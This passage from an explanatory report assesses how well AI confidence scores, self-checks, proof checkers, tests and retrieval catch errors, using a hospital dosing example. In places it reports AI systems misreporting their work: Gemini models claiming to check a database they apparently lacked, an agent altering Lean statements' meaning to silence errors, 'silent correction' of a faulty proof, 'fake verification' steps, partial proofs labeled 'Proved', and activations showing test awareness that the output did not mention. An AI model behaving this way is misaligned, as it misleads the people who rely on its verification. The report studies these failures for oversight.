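where a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural ones. Ten different answers would give 2.30, the maximum, and ten identical answers give 0. In this case 0.90 is a useful warning, because the most common answer is the wrong dose. But if the model had learned the standard adult dose so firmly that it wrote 500 mg all ten times, the entropy would be 0, exactly as it would be for ten correct answers.

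Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They say the method does not help with errors that the model learned from its training text and repeats consistently.

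The tests of semantic entropy covered six open models and five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and simple mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, averaged 0.691, P(True) averaged 0.698, and a probe on the model's activations averaged 0.687. Some of semantic entropy's mistakes came from how answers were grouped. In one case, the software flagged a correct answer because it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched.

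A longer text needs an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different things. The software splits the text into single claims, writes questions for each claim that the claim would answer, and has the model answer every question three more times. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

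Later results for a similar approach are weaker. *One Axis, No Brake*, a July 2026 paper by Hu at the Illinois Institute of Technology, measured how much repeated multiple-choice answers varied in three newer open models and found AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.71. Taking more samples hardly helped. The questions in TruthfulQA are built around common misconceptions, which a model is likely to repeat from sample to sample. On that set, going from 6 samples to 24 raised one model's AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.57.

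*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", where it would be one of several layers of protection. The gate would stop a dose that the model had more or less made up. It would be much less dependable at catching a standard adult dose given to a patient with failing kidneys, because that error comes from a pattern the model has seen many times.

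### Reading the activations

A linear probe takes a list of activations, often thousands of numbers, from one point in the model's processing. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total predicts a correct answer. Researchers set the weights using questions for which they already know whether the model answered correctly.

Pacchiardi, Padrés Masdemont and Africa (2025) used a model's activations, recorded after it had read a question but before it had written anything, to predict whether it would answer correctly. They tested three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia predicted success on other trivia and on quite different sets of factual questions, and did better than methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has also found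 that when a model has to recall an attribute of a particular person or thing, simple patterns in its activations indicate whether it will recall the right one, even if the formatting of the question changes slightly.

Researchers disagree about how well probes transfer to new subjects. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a probe performed worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset. Hu cites a 2025 finding by Orgad and colleagues that a probe can be more accurate on some tasks but fail to transfer between skills. These results are compatible with Pacchiardi and colleagues' if a probe transfers between kinds of factual recall but not from recall to, say, calculation. A hospital would still need to test a probe trained on trivia on dosing questions before relying on it.

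It is also unclear whether the signal concerns the model or the question, because a probe could succeed by detecting that a question is hard for almost any model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing classifiers trained on a model's own activations with classifiers trained on other models' activations for the same questions. Kadavath and colleagues had found a small advantage for self-prediction in two models of similar ability, each of which was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. By contrast, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) concludes that predicting correctness is a general skill that does not depend on introspection, based on tests on five model families of a model trained on records of past right and wrong answers.

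A warning that a question is hard is useful to a doctor whatever produces it. But a signal of general difficulty will miss a question that most models answer correctly and this one gets wrong.

Newer tools try to turn activations into readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description. A better reconstruction means that the description carried more information about them. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its written output did not mention this.

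A tool like this might one day show that a model had internal signs of doubt about a dose it stated confidently. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and the audit examined the model's behavior rather than the accuracy of its facts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now puts more effort into monitoring activations, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitoring.

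### Ranking answers by risk

Hu provides the broadest comparison of these signals. Across six families of open models, the best signal for each model and dataset had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89. The AUROC depended on both the model and the questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.89 on ARC, a set of school science questions, but only 0.68 on TruthfulQA.

In the Qwen family, the score on ARC leveled off at about 0.8 as models got larger, up to 72 billion parameters. Models trained to reason at length scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Combining three signals did slightly worse on average than using the best one alone. On mathematics problems without answer options, scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.85. Hu used only 200 questions for most of these scores, and a better probe might score higher. None of the models was close to the current frontier, so these scores are only a rough guide to what a hospital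 would get from a leading model today.

A rough calculation shows what such scores are worth in practice. Assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The hospital sends every dose that scores below a cut-off to the pharmacist, and sets the cut-off high enough to flag nine in ten wrong doses:

| AUROC | Share of correct doses also flagged |
|---|---|
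| 0.64 (lowest in Hu) | 78% |
| 0.79 (semantic entropy in Farquhar and colleagues) | 56% |
| 0.89 (highest in Hu) | 33% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 doses are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.89, the pharmacist would review about 350 doses and see 45 of the wrong ones. A random 350 would include only about 18. The signal is therefore useful for deciding which answers to check first, because the pharmacist would see two and a half times as many wrong doses in the same number of reviews.

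A high confidence score is a much weaker reason to leave an answer unchecked. The five wrong doses that pass have high scores, as the correct doses do, so the scores don't distinguish them. To certify a single dose, the hospital would need a score above which errors almost never occur. GPT-5.2 came close to that on proofs, but GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong about one time in six at 98% confidence. The hospital would therefore have to establish the cut-off on its own dosing questions, and again whenever the model changed.

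## Can a model find its own mistakes by checking its answer again?

A hospital that cannot rely on its assistant's confidence scores could give each dose back to the assistant and ask whether it is correct. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so the model might catch a mistake it has just made. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them.

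### Why checking can be easier

A Sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Many other problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but, as far as anyone knows, cannot find quickly. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this difference a computational gap and distinguish it from factual and aesthetic gaps, which have different causes.

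For factual questions, the difference between producing an answer and checking it resembles the difference between recall and recognition in people. Someone who cannot name the capital of Australia may still recognize "Canberra" on hearing it. Similarly, a language model only has to choose between "true" and "false" to verify a statement, whereas it has to pick the right tokens, one after another, from its whole vocabulary to produce the answer.

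Aesthetic gaps are gaps between judging quality and producing it. People can see that a Shakespeare play is brilliant without being able to write one, and a model can sometimes prefer a better text that it can't match. These gaps are the hardest to measure because there is no answer key.

An assistant could give a wrong dose because it miscalculated or because it lacked a fact. If it has learned the rule for kidney patients, redoing the calculation may expose the error, but without the rule it lacks the information to judge the dose. Davidson and colleagues' experiments concern the stage in between, when a model has learned enough to recognize the right answer but not enough to produce it.

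### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

This stage is hard to study with real facts because nobody knows how often a given fact appears in a model's training text. Davidson and colleagues therefore used 150 invented facts, 25 in each of six subjects such as medicine and politics. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained open models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. They used a smaller model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

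After each round of training, the researchers asked three kinds of question that the training text did not contain:

- What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari?
- Is Hoibalbali the cure?
- Is some other drug, which is not the cure, the cure?

Verification accuracy was the average of the model's scores on the true and false statements, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%.

All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could distinguish true statements from false ones well above chance but almost never answered the open question correctly. More training usually closed this gap, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss, the error measure developers normally watch, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

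The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. Their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined gradually and leveled off. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since guessing earns 50% on verification and almost nothing on open questions. But guessing cannot explain why verification leveled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained on the invented facts for longer.

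### Old answers that still pass

In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence about a fact to give a new answer, and continued training. When asked the open question, the models switched to the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. When asked to verify, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. It arises because the new sentences state the new answer but not that the old one is wrong, which is often true of real updates too.

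Suppose new guidance lowers the fictional antibiotic's kidney dose from 250 mg to 200 mg, and the hospital's assistant learns this in training. It might then recommend 200 mg to every doctor who asks for the dose, but still approve a 250 mg order from a doctor who has not heard of the change. Testing the assistant only on open questions would not reveal the problem.

Leading models show a weaker form of the same behavior. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a given place on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American music chart, in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that place the week before or after than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The effect faded as the weeks got further apart.

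### Tests on leading models

Outside researchers cannot control what GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 is trained on, so Davidson and colleagues compared facts that receive different amounts of coverage. They used closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, NBA basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They made false statements by randomly altering the true figures, for example by changing a basketball score by up to ten points.

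The results followed the same pattern as those for the invented facts. With very little coverage, models could neither produce nor verify the figures. With more coverage, they could verify figures that they could not reliably produce, and with heavy coverage they could do both. They could never do both for lottery numbers, even recent ones.

For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model will accept only the right score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither, so the two people at least know to look the score up.

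The averages across all three kinds of data are less encouraging:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Produces the right answer | Accepts a true statement | Rejects a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | low | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 45% | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | low | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | medium | 31% | 91% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | medium | 64% | 86% | 84% |

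The last column matters most for safety, because a false statement that the model fails to reject is a false acceptance. GPT-5.4 accepted more than a third of the false statements. More reasoning did not help it produce answers, presumably because reasoning cannot recover a lottery number that the model never learned. More reasoning also made the two OpenAI models accept more statements, both true and false, and GPT-5.4 mini at medium effort accepted 57% of the false ones.

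Every model gave a verdict on every statement it was asked to verify. This included the smallest, GPT-5.4 nano, which declined most open questions about the less-covered data, sensibly, because it got almost none of them right. The Gemini models often wrote that they were checking a database, although as far as the researchers knew they had no access to web search. A doctor who reads that the assistant has "checked the formulary" would need other evidence that it did.

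### What a fallible checker is worth

Suppose the hospital's assistant recommends 1,000 doses and 900 of them are right. A checker passes 95% of the right doses and 40% of the wrong ones, so 855 right and 40 wrong doses get through. Of the doses that pass, 4.5% are wrong, down from 10%. The checker withholds 105 doses, 45 of which were right.

A laxer checker that passes 90% of the wrong doses lets through 90 of them, along with the same 855 right ones. Of the doses that pass, 9.5% are wrong, so the check has achieved almost nothing, although it still counts as verification.

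| Right before the check | Share of right doses passed | Share of wrong doses passed | Wrong among those passed | Withheld | Right among those withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 40% | 4.5% | 10.5% | 43% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 9.5% | 5.5% | 82% |
| 99% | 95% | 40% | 0.4% | 5.6% | 89% |

The last row pairs the stricter checker with a better assistant. Few errors remain, but a pharmacist who reviews the withheld doses will find that about nine in ten are right.

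A short formula gives the effect of any such check:

wrong : right after the check = (wrong : right before) × (share of wrong passed ÷ share of right passed).

For the stricter checker, this is 100/900 × 0.40/0.95, or about 0.047, which is 40 wrong doses to 855 right ones. By the same formula, if the hospital tolerates only one wrong dose in every 1,000 that pass, and the assistant is right 90% of the time, a checker that passes 95% of right doses must pass fewer than 1% of wrong ones.

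A model that neglects kidney function the first time it checks a dose will probably neglect it again when it repeats the check. The second check will therefore probably catch fewer errors than an independent one would. If the two checks were independent, only 16 of the 100 wrong doses would pass both, and under 2% of the passed doses would be wrong.

A checker's overall accuracy can be misleading. The stricter checker judges 91.5% of the doses correctly, but a checker that passes everything still judges 90% correctly. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a checker that always gives the more common verdict. That leaves the stricter checker with only 1.5 points, even though it stops 60 wrong doses. It is more useful for a hospital to know the share of wrong doses that the checker passes and the share of right doses that it withholds.

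### Checking one's own answers and other models' answers

Based on its results on basketball scores, GPT-5.4 would be a fairly good checker of its own answers if it judged its own wrong scores as strictly as scores that someone altered at random. If half its answers are right, and it passes 80% of right scores and 12% of wrong ones, then 13% of the passed answers would be wrong instead of 50%. But it may well pass its own wrong scores more often than that, because a model that produced a wrong score already had some tendency to rate it as likely.

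Early researchers were pessimistic about self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its answer without outside help. Huang and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *Large language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet*, though "yet" left open whether better models could. Stechly and colleagues were similarly skeptical that models could verify their own answers.

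Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems. The models solved the problems and also judged solutions, both their own and other models'. The researchers measured the benefit as

verifier gain = accuracy among the passed answers − accuracy before the check.

In the hospital example, the stricter checker has a gain of 5.5 percentage points and the laxer one a gain of 0.5. The measure also predicts the improvement when a model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues ran this procedure with 144 solver-checker pairs, allowing up to ten attempts, and the improvements closely followed the predicted gains.

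Checking helped least when models checked their own answers, slightly more when the checker was another model from the same family, and most when the checker came from a different family. Better problem-solvers were more accurate checkers overall, but they were also more likely to pass a wrong answer if they or a model from their own family had written it. Across pairs of different models, checkers passed more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the ones they were judging.

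Training the Qwen3 models to reason raised their accuracy at solving problems by 35 percentage points on average, but it also made them pass more of their own wrong answers. It made them considerably better at checking answers from other model families. A hospital that wants a second opinion on a dose would probably do better to get it from a different company's model.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a second pass adds little because reasoning models already check themselves as they work. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This fits the results, but the phrases are weak evidence that any checking took place. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses which found that most such steps are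 "fake verification" with little effect on the final answer.

Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for commonsense or scientific knowledge. Lu and colleagues explain that judging an answer about chemistry, for example, takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one.

That seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models can verify facts they cannot produce, but differences between the two tests could explain this. Most of Lu and colleagues' knowledge questions were multiple-choice, so answering them already meant recognizing the right answer, and a separate check had little advantage over that. The wrong answers also came from models, and were probably harder to reject than randomly altered figures. If this is right, recognition helps most when a model checks someone else's claim, such as a dose a doctor has written, and much less when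 it checks its own.

### Training a model to check itself

The models in those tests had no special training in judging their own work. Chen and colleagues added this training, using mathematics problems and three small Qwen2.5 models. They trained one copy of each model by rewarding it for correct solutions, and another only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. A program supplied the right verdicts by comparing each solution with a reference answer. Half the solutions in each batch were wrong, so a model could not do well by approving everything.

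Training to solve did not bring a corresponding improvement in self-checking, even on the same kind of problem. Training to self-check, on the other hand, made the models better at solving. On average over six sets of mathematics problems, they solved about as many as the models that had trained on solving:

| Model size (parameters) | Problems solved after training to solve | Problems solved after training to self-check | Average length of a solution, in tokens |
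|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 and 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 and 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 and 1,152 |

The first number in the last column is the solution length after training to solve. The self-checking models wrote much shorter solutions, and the largest used only about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues think this is because a model that can recognize when a solution is going wrong makes fewer pointless checks.

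They also had the models judge solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Training to self-check raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46% to 62%, while training to solve left it at 46%. Training to solve lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60% to 55%. But the largest model's accuracy rose from 64% to 69% after training to solve, nearly as much as after training to self-check, which raised it to just under 70%. The claim that learning to solve does not teach a model to check may therefore hold less well for larger models, at least when they judge another model's work.

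These results suggest that poor self-checking comes partly from what developers reward. Training models both to check their own answers and to solve problems, either by starting with self-checking or by alternating between the two, gave better results than training them only to solve problems.

The method needs a reference answer for every training problem, though, and these are easier to find for mathematics than for medicine. A hospital could have pharmacists label thousands of the assistant's doses as right or wrong. The trained model might then catch calculation errors, but it would be less likely to catch an error about a drug missing from the pharmacists' examples.

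### Judging work that has no answer key

Many of the tasks people give these systems, such as writing a research plan or summarizing a patient's history, have no single right answer. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees.

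A model could improve such work by revising it, but only if it judges its own drafts fairly. Language models used as judges "recognize and favor their own generations", according to the title of a 2024 paper by Panickssery and colleagues that Lu and colleagues cite. But Davidson and colleagues mention earlier work in which models preferred the output of stronger models to their own.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good research ideas from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because the researchers were confident and the two scores were at least two points apart. A model sees both proposals in a pair and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

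The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near 50%. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could easily explain their scores. The test used so few pairs that each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. It therefore cannot rank the models, and even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

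The answer key is also uncertain. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and agreement reached 77% only after discussion and the selection of clear-cut pairs. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor Fable 5 a fair chance, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web.

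Models do much better at research when they can see how their ideas turn out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human expert attempts, matching their scores with less than half the computing time for experiments. This estimate is rough, and the advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 times to over 4 times. In TasteVal the model could see when an idea led to a bad result and act on it, whereas in TASTE it had only the text of the two proposals. TasteVal and TASTE also differ in their tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of feedback.

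## What can databases, tests and proof checkers establish?

In TasteVal, models could run experiments and learn from the results, which came from outside the model. Proof checkers, test suites and databases can do something similar for other kinds of output. They differ a good deal in how much a pass establishes:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The statement follows from the axioms, in every case it covers | Whether it is the statement people meant |
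| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on the cases tried | All other cases, and whether the expected results are right |
| Database lookup | The output matches an entry | Whether the entry is right, and whether it is the relevant one |
| Retrieved document | A text on the subject exists | Whether the text supports the claim |

### How a proof checker works

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls a proof formal if it has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that a computer generally does it. Lean is a programming language and proof checker built for this purpose.

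Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, work through a small example. For any two numbers a and b that are zero or more, √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2. If a is 2 and b is 8, for instance, the left side is 4 and the right side is 5. A Lean proof of the general claim goes like this:

1. The author writes the statement in Lean's language, including the conditions a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.
2. The author writes the argument. A square is never negative, so (√a − √b)² ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0, which rearranges to the claim. The argument can use results from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and the author can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", which Lean flags.
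3. Lean expands the argument into a proof term, an expression that spells out every step.
4. The kernel, the core program that everything else in Lean relies on, checks that the term really is a proof of the statement. If any step doesn't follow, it rejects the term.

The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author. A proof that passes covers every a and b, whereas a program that tested a million pairs would leave all the others unchecked. The kernel probably has the lowest rate of false acceptance of any verifier in use.

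That rate is not quite zero. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false proof through. An author can also cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and sets out a series of increasingly strict checks:

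- Compiling the code catches unfinished steps and honest mistakes.
- Listing the axioms that the proof uses catches gaps in the results it depends on, and any extra assumption the author has slipped in.
- Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel catches code that added a theorem without having it checked.
- A tool called Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy that someone wrote separately. This catches code that changes what the statement means.

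### AI proofs that need no trust in the AI

In November 2026, AI systems settled a problem, open since the late 1970s, about two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of an n × n grid with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of n. Leslie Valiant conjectured that this is impossible for the permanent, a claim known as VP ≠ VNP.

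Anthropic released a proof on November 23, and OpenAI released another later that day. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c (log n)^(1/3))

operations, where c is a positive constant. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the whole expression eventually overtakes n², n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. OpenAI's bound is slightly lower, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the true cost could still be far higher than either bound.

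Both proofs come with Lean versions, which Aaronson says certify them well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally require. Aaronson, a specialist in this field, could accept the result a day after its release even though he said he understood only a little of the argument.

The next day OpenAI released a proof about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies and is used in every MRI scanner. The standard method takes about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI proved that, in the usual theoretical model, the minimum is about N√(log N). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes how a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the Lean proof within a day on a single Apple computer. The build took about four hours and found no unfinished steps or extra axioms. Ikesan also tested the check by changing an exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the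 check correctly rejected the altered version.

Ikesan's rebuild used only Lean's standard kernel, needed four manual patches, and did not include the official sandboxed comparison. The Lean code also omits one result in the paper, about multiplying polynomials. The theorem covers only the number of arithmetic operations, not the time spent moving data, which dominates the running time of real programs, so it does not imply that scanners will be faster.

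An even larger proof got a more thorough check. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, as 17 million lines of Lean code, more than any person could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers in different programming languages had accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent kernels checked the full proof in under 28 minutes.

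Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Anyone can rerun them, and many people did, so the results don't depend on trusting the agent.

Unlike most problems, the Riemann hypothesis also had a formal statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement.

### Proving the wrong statement

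In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena reports that three had been retracted by mid-November because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is evidence in Lean's favor. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the papers, repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

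Lean code does not by itself guarantee that a paper's main result has been checked, though. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon, Xena counts about 38 theorems out of 290 for which the Lean code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could have wrongly assumed that it did.

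Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes this, rather than bugs in Lean, as the issue with Lean-checked proofs. Some mistakes in a formal statement come to light because they make it impossible to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the formal statement omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, it is false and cannot be proved. A mistake that weakens the statement is harder to notice. If Mickus and Petkevičius's inequality required a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1, Lean would still accept a proof, but the theorem would no longer cover a = b = 0.5.

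In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make such slips. They had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. Both judges also translated statements, so they sometimes graded their own work. On a random sample of 59 translations, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

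An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and access to Lean, produced 198 translations that compiled, but only 131 were judged faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were wrong. So at least 27% of the statements that Lean accepted as well formed had a different meaning from the textbook's.

Some of these errors came from conventions in the library. One textbook statement says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib gives every matrix an inverse, using zero where none exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions but does not contain the identity. Hospital software can fail the same way. If it stores a missing kidney test as a normal result, a rule that limits the dose for "patients with an abnormal kidney test" will not apply to patients who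 were never tested.

Feedback from Lean made the agent much more productive and also less careful, in a sense:

| GPT-5.2 | Compiled | Passed as faithful | Compiled but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| without tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| with feedback from Lean only | 203 | 127 | 76 |

The model revised each translation until the error messages stopped, and an easy way to stop them is to change what the statement means.

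Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced without tools. A review of the 54 translations that compiled but were rejected found four real errors. Most of the other rejections came from mistakes by GPT-5.2 or defects in the textbook statements. Once errors become rare, most of any checker's rejections are false alarms, as with the doses withheld from the 99% accurate assistant. However, Zhang and colleagues did not review the accepted translations, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, so the true error rate could be higher.

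AI judges also make different kinds of errors. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged to be properly formalized were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake but recognized only about half of the properly formalized statements. In their own audit of a project on faster multiplication, Mickus and Petkevičius found that five of ten goals were labeled "Proved", but only three of those had been proved in full and the other two only for special cases.

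Even a Lean proof of the right theorem does not certify the written argument that came with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They told the model to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and produced a valid proof. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction".

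Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest Lean version requires five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and make no claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that it still needs ordinary peer review. The mismatch hardly matters to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It would matter to a hospital that used a formal checker on the assistant's reasoning about a dose, because the formal version could silently correct an error and the doctor could then receive a misleading explanation marked as verified.

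### Test suites

Most software has no formal proof. Programmers run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the answers they expect. Suppose the hospital has a model write a dosing calculator and checks it with 40 test patients, all with healthy kidneys and a correct dose of 500 mg. A program that returns 500 mg for everybody passes all 40 tests. One test patient with failing kidneys would expose the fault, but only if whoever wrote the tests thought to include one and knew that the correct dose was 250 mg.

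If the same model writes both a drug-dosing program and its tests, it may well leave kidney function out of both. Tests written by a pharmacist are more useful because a pharmacist, like a checker from a different model family, is less likely to make the same mistake.

Instead of relying on tests, a developer could prove that, for all possible inputs, the program gives at most 250 mg to every patient whose kidney function is below a certain threshold. The developer would still have to choose the threshold, and the proof would succeed even if that threshold were wrong. Tests have a small advantage here, because a pharmacist can judge whether 250 mg is right for a particular patient much more easily than they can read a formal specification.

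### Retrieved documents and citations

Few questions in medicine or law have a formal statement to prove. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. The model can then cite its sources. A citation can fail in several ways, which call for different checks:

| Failure | In the dose example | What would catch it |
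|---|---|---|
| The source is missing | The assistant cites a guideline that does not exist | A search of the catalogue |
| The source is the wrong one | It cites a real guideline that is out of date, or meant for children | A comparison of the date and the patient group |
| The source does not support the claim | It cites the current kidney guideline for 500 mg, but the guideline gives 250 mg | Reading the passage |

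A simple program can do the first check, which all the invented cases found in court filings would have failed. The last check requires a person or model to understand the passage, and a real citation probably makes readers less likely to do this check.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial legal research tools that use retrieval, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, on just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, with Westlaw's the highest. GPT-4 without retrieval did worse than all three. In one case, Lexis+ AI relied on an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned. Because the ruling was real, searching a catalogue to confirm that it existed would not have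 caught the error.

The tests date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to how these products perform now. The tests still show that a tool can retrieve real documents and give many wrong answers.

### Why extra layers withhold answers instead of fixing them

Companies often combine several checks. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a benchmark of six such checks in a system that extracts records. Voting among several answers and having the model correct itself only withheld doubtful records and did not recover lost accuracy. Deterministic checks, which apply a fixed rule and always return the same result for the same input, did better than paid models.

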